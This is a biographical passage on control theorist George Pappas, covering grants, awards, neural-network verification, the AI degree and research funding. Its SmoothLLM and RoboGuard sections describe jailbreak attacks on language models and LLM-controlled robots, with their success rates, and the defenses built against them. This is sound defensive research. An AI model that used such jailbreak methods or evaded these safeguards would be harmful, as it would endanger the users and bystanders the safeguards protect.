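All of this assumes a linear plant whose equations the designer knows. The scheme suits such plants when their sensors and actuators are spread over a wide area. PRECISE Center's *Wireless Control Networks* lists building control and industrial processes as uses.

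### The 2017 Army robotics grant

In October 2017 the US Army Research Laboratory awarded Penn's engineering school $27 million over five years for research on robot teams (Lerner, 2017, *Penn Engineering to Develop Intelligent, Adaptive and Resilient Robot Teams*). The program, called Distributed and Collaborative Intelligent Systems and Technology (DCIST), was to combine different kinds of robots and sensors that could reorganize themselves if some of them crashed or the GPS signal failed. Penn led it with the Army laboratory, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Georgia Institute of Technology, and three California universities also took part.

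Pappas was one of several Penn researchers on the program. Kumar, by then dean of the engineering school, directed it. The Daily Pennsylvanian later wrote that "Pappas and a group of researchers" had received the money, which overstates his role.

In describing the purpose, Penn's announcement emphasized search and rescue, disaster response and humanitarian missions, while the U.S. Army's *Battlefield internet technologies, interconnected robots focus of new Army programs* emphasized teams of soldiers and machines that would face "dynamic threats" and give the Army technical and operational superiority.

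### Awards and trainees

While he was chair, Pappas received several more honors, which the IEEE Control Systems Society lists in its biography of him:

- 2014 and 2016: the O. Hugo Schuck Best Paper Award, for papers at the American Control Conference.
- 2015: Penn's George H. Heilmeier Faculty Award for Excellence in Research.
- 2017: the best paper award at ICRA, the International Conference on Robotics and Automation.
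- 2017: the Penn Provost's Award for Distinguished PhD Teaching and Mentoring.
- 2019: election as a fellow of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), for "contributions to hybrid and networked control systems with applications to robotics".

The biography doesn't name the three winning papers. IFAC elected 25 fellows for 2017 to 2020, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn professor awarded IFAC Fellowship for systemic engineering research*.

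Pappas described how he trains researchers in an interview, GRASP Lab's *George Pappas Receives IEEE Kirchmayer Award* (2025). He named Shankar Sastry as his doctoral adviser, which confirms the Academic Tree entry, and said he had tried to copy Sastry's combination of a strong scientific vision and exceptional students. He calls his approach "student-centric" rather than project-based, and tries to match each student's research to their interests and ambitions.

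He also said that universities praise work across disciplines but still hire, promote and give awards largely within them. In response, he has helped build new research communities, such as the one for cyber-physical systems, where young researchers whose work doesn't fit a single department can gain recognition.

A biography that appears to come from his own website credits Pappas with mentoring "more than fifty students and postdocs, now faculty in leading universities worldwide." Read literally, this means more than fifty of his trainees became professors, but the biography has no list of names to check the figure against. One documented case is Paulo Tabuada, who was an assistant professor at the University of California, Los Angeles by the fall of 2006. Penn Engineering's *George Pappas Receives IEEE Kirchmayer Award* more cautiously credits Pappas with mentoring "dozens of graduate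 students".

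## Neural network safety, the AI degree and research leadership, 2019 to 2026

While he was department chair, Pappas began publishing on the safety of neural networks, which engineers were starting to use in self-driving cars and aircraft collision avoidance. A neural network learns its behavior from examples, so no engineer writes the rules it follows. A change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image.

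### Proving limits on a network's output

In *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019), Pappas and two members of his department, Mahyar Fazlyab and Manfred Morari, developed a way to prove limits on what a neural network can output. The user specifies a set of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and the method calculates a region that contains all the resulting outputs. If the whole region is safe, the network is safe for those inputs, but as with approximate bisimulation, a failed check is inconclusive.

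A network consists of layers of units. Each unit adds up its inputs with certain weights and then applies a fixed function to the sum. The most common choice is the ReLU, y = max(0, x), which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The weighted sums are easy to analyze, but the ReLU is not, so the method replaces it with three constraints:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y(y − x) = 0

The third constraint means y is either 0 or x, and the first two mean it is the larger of them. So if x is between −1 and 1, y is at most 1.

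That argument goes through the two cases one at a time. A network with 100 units can have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to check. A semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently, replaces the cases with algebra. For the single unit, it can use this identity:

1 − y = ½(1 − x²) − y(y − x) + ½(x − y)² + ½(y − 1)²

The first term on the right can't be negative, because x lies between −1 and 1. The second is zero, and squares are never negative. So 1 − y can't be negative, which means y is at most 1. The program looks for weights for the constraints, here ½ and −1, that leave only squares. For a whole network, it looks for one such identity that covers all the units and makes the bound as low as it can. With many units, there may be no such weights for the true maximum, and the bound is then too high.

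An earlier semidefinite method had used the same three constraints. Fazlyab and his co-authors added another. Because every unit applies the same function, the difference between any two units' outputs must lie between zero and the difference between their inputs. The new constraint tightened the bounds, especially in deep networks. But a network with 1,000 units has almost 500,000 pairs, so using all of them soon takes too much computation.

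The researchers compared four methods on random networks with ten inputs and one output. These are the averages over 100 networks of each depth:

| Hidden layers | True maximum | New bound | Earlier semidefinite bound | Linear programming bound | Time for new bound (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 | 8.3 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 | 34.2 |
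| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 | 79.0 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 | 164.6 |

The new bound was about 5 percent too high with one hidden layer and about 24 percent too high with two. The exact method took 0.04 seconds for one layer and 26 seconds for two. There are no exact values for deeper networks, so it is unclear how much of the growth to 218.8 comes from looser bounds. Linear programming took almost no time, but at five layers its bound was nearly 14 times higher than the new one.

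Another test was closer to Pappas's earlier work. The researchers trained a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units to imitate a controller for an unstable system with two variables. They then proved that if both variables start between −0.65 and 0.65, they stay in that range forever. They only had to show that one step from any point in this square ends inside it. The controller was supposed to keep both variables between −5 and 5, so the proof covered only a small part of the permitted range.

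Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that semidefinite methods remain impractical above about 10,000 neurons, while a faster technique called bound propagation can handle millions. It calculates simple linear bounds one layer at a time, usually on graphics processors. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the best tools at the field's annual competition combined bound propagation with branch-and-bound, which splits a hard problem into easier cases. One of the competition's test networks has 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers), but some of the questions about it involve changing only one pixel.

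Bound propagation is fast because it ignores many of the connections between neurons that semidefinite programs capture. Recent work tries to combine the advantages of both methods. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a semidefinite argument to derive better bounds for each layer and was tested on networks with up to 65,000 neurons. The 2026 paper improved on this for networks not trained to be easy to verify. On one image classifier, the 2025 method proved that 9 percent of test images were safe from small changes, while the new method, with branch-and-bound, proved it for 49 percent. Known attacks failed on 63.5 percent, so some images are neither proven safe nor known to be vulnerable.

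Pappas, Fazlyab and Morari received the IEEE Control Systems Society's 2024 Axelby award for their paper, published in the society's journal in January 2022. It was Pappas's second, after one in 2009. He said that the paper showed that "control systems will be critical in ensuring the safety of neural networks", according to GRASP Lab's *George Pappas and Nikolai Matni Receive 2024 IEEE Control Systems Society Best Paper Awards* (2024). The paper's results support the more modest claim that quadratic constraints, a tool from control theory, can give useful guarantees for small networks. The hybrid methods suggest that semidefinite programming can also help with larger ones.

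### SmoothLLM

Language models are harder to verify because they have billions of parameters and no formula defines a harmful answer. Pappas worked with Alexander Robey, Hamed Hassani and Eric Wong, then all at Penn, on a statistical defense against jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a language model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. They described the defense in *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023).

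Some jailbreaks depend on an exact string of characters added to a request, and they usually fail if a few of those characters change. SmoothLLM makes several copies of every prompt and randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each. The language model answers all the copies, and a separate test classifies each answer as harmful or not. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers in the majority. It doesn't require retraining the model or access to its internals.

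The vote makes a fairly reliable defense much more reliable. If α is the probability that one altered copy gets a safe answer, the defense succeeds with N copies when at least half of the answers are safe:

P(success) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If α is 0.8, ten copies raise the defense's success rate from 80 to about 99 percent. But if α is 0.4, ten copies lower it to about 37 percent, and twenty lower it to about 24 percent. The defense therefore works only if the random changes stop the attack more often than not.

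Without a defense, a leading attack of this type succeeded 98 percent of the time on Vicuna and 51 percent on Llama 2, both open models. It succeeded less than 1 percent of the time when SmoothLLM used more than six copies and replaced characters at random positions. Even two copies reduced the rates to about 14 percent on Vicuna and 3 percent on Llama 2. An attack designed against SmoothLLM did no better. Jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences were harder to stop, since their effect depends less on exact characters. SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of one such attack on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

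The defense has two main drawbacks. The model has to answer N times as many prompts, and the random changes also damage ordinary questions. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, with 5 percent of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent. The researchers also reported a variant that avoided the loss on an instruction-following test.

SmoothLLM came with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee depends on a strong assumption, called k-instability, that an attack always fails once k or more of its added characters have changed. The average Llama 2 prompt in the study had 168 characters, 95 of which belonged to the attack. Changing 10 percent of the prompt would replace 16 characters, about nine of them in the attack. If five changes were always enough to stop the attack, almost every altered copy would be safe.

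That assumption "rarely holds in practice", according to Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*. When they measured attacks on the same two models, in versions with 7 billion parameters, success fell gradually as more characters changed, and it didn't reach zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the success rate after k changes was roughly

0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

This gives about 4 percent after six changes, and the formula never falls below 1.3 percent. Kumarappan and Mehrotra replaced the original assumption with a weaker one, that an attack fails with at least a chosen probability after k changes. They calculated that if an attack has a 95 percent chance of failing after six changes, about ten copies would typically be enough for the whole defense to succeed 95 percent of the time. The new guarantee is more realistic, but someone has to measure the success rate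 separately for each model and type of attack, and new attacks may behave differently.

Robey and his co-authors had suggested rewording prompts instead of changing their characters, to do less damage to ordinary questions. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) presents such a defense, which changes prompts while preserving their meaning. In tests with three models and three attacks, it balanced safety and normal performance better than the other defenses tested.

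### RoboGuard

Language models can also plan a robot's actions, in which case a jailbreak can cause physical harm. Pappas and several collaborators had studied such attacks and found that even commercial robots were vulnerable. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), by Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues including Hassani, Kumar and Pappas, presented their defense, RoboGuard. It uses temporal logic, which Pappas had used for robot planning in the 2000s. A journal accepted the paper in February 2026.

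RoboGuard checks each plan before the robot carries it out. Its designer writes general safety rules in ordinary language, such as "avoid hazardous areas". A second language model then combines these rules with the robot's current map and writes specific requirements in temporal logic. This model never sees users' messages, so users can't jailbreak it directly.

In the four-room example from Pappas's earlier work, a person had to write the requirement □¬D ("never enter D") by hand. With RoboGuard, the second language model can write that requirement if the robot's map shows a chemical spill in D. A conventional program then translates the requirement into a Büchi automaton and uses the automaton to check the proposed plan. A plan to visit B and then C passes, but RoboGuard rejects a plan that includes D and replaces it with the safety requirements.

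Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven types of harmful behavior, including blocking an emergency exit and running into a person. They wrote ten versions of each request and tried them in three kinds of simulated environments. The strongest attack made the unprotected robot accept unsafe plans 92.3 percent of the time, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3 percent. It didn't block any of the safe tasks. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal requirements and the robot's map, the rate rose to 5.2 percent.

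They also tried 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot. The attack worked every time without RoboGuard and never with it. These scenarios were easier than the simulated ones. In one trial, the robot was asked to find a person and run into them. At first the map showed no people, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a requirement that kept it from driving into that person.

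The researchers proved that the final check always enforces the temporal logic requirements, whatever plan the robot's language model proposes. The proof doesn't cover whether those requirements are the right ones, and the failures occurred when they were not. The second language model sometimes missed a danger that depended on context, for example that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Without step-by-step reasoning, the success rate of attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent.

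RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map, much as Pappas's 2009 planning method depended on accurate sensors. If the map leaves out a person, the system has no basis for writing a requirement that protects them. Larger maps and longer lists of rules will give the language model more to process. Temporal logic is also poorly suited to some dangers, such as those that depend on how a robot's speed and momentum affect its motion.

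### The AI degree and the associate deanship

On February 6, 2024, Penn announced that the National Academy of Engineering had elected Pappas a member for "contributions in analysis, synthesis, and control of safety-critical cyber-physical systems". Wojcik reported that he was one of 114 new US members that year. The citation describes his work on physical systems since Berkeley and doesn't mention neural networks or language models.

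The same month, Penn announced a bachelor's degree in artificial intelligence, which Pappas would lead. It was the first undergraduate engineering degree of its kind in the Ivy League, according to Penn Today. Raj and Neera Singh, who had made their careers in technology, funded the program's leadership, faculty and facilities. The first students transferred from other programs at Penn and started in the fall of 2024. Students from outside Penn could apply to start a year later. The courses include machine learning, algorithms, data analysis and advanced robotics. Pappas said that realizing AI's potential for social good was "one of the paramount challenges confronting engineering".

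The Singh program now also includes an online master's degree, which the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch directs. Pappas directs the bachelor's program, according to Penn Engineering's *The Raj and Neera Singh Program in Artificial Intelligence*.

Pappas was also associate dean for research by December 2024. He probably took the post after February 2024, because neither of Penn's announcements that month mentions it. By April 2026 his title had become associate dean for research and innovation.

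In that role he helps run the Futures Fund, which the engineering school launched on March 27, 2026. The school wants to raise $200 million from donors over five years (Scheffler, 2026, *Penn Engineering Futures Fund to Raise $200M for Innovation in Research*). The money is for new approaches to teaching and for early-stage research in health, sustainable infrastructure and "physical intelligence", which includes robotics and AI. The fund is partly a response to cuts in federal research funding in 2025.

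Pappas explained the first round in The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Breaking down Penn Engineering's $200 million research fund* (2026). Faculty had submitted 54 proposals, mostly to support doctoral students' work, and the school planned to choose about ten in May. Each project could receive up to $200,000 over two years, so the first round would cost at most about $2 million. Donors had pledged up to $40 million by then, and Pappas expected a second round to open in August.

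He said the school would judge proposals by their field, whether they had clear goals and milestones, and their "amplification potential", meaning the chance that a small grant would lead to something larger, such as a startup or a major government project. He was also interested in risky ideas that governments and companies had not yet considered.

According to Penn Engineering's *Futures Fund Partnership for Innovation*, Kumar directs the fund as dean and consults the associate dean, so Pappas advises on the awards but doesn't make the final decision. Donors can direct their gifts to a particular field, and the largest donors sit on the fund's advisory board. Penn Engineering's page on the fund does not name any winning projects.
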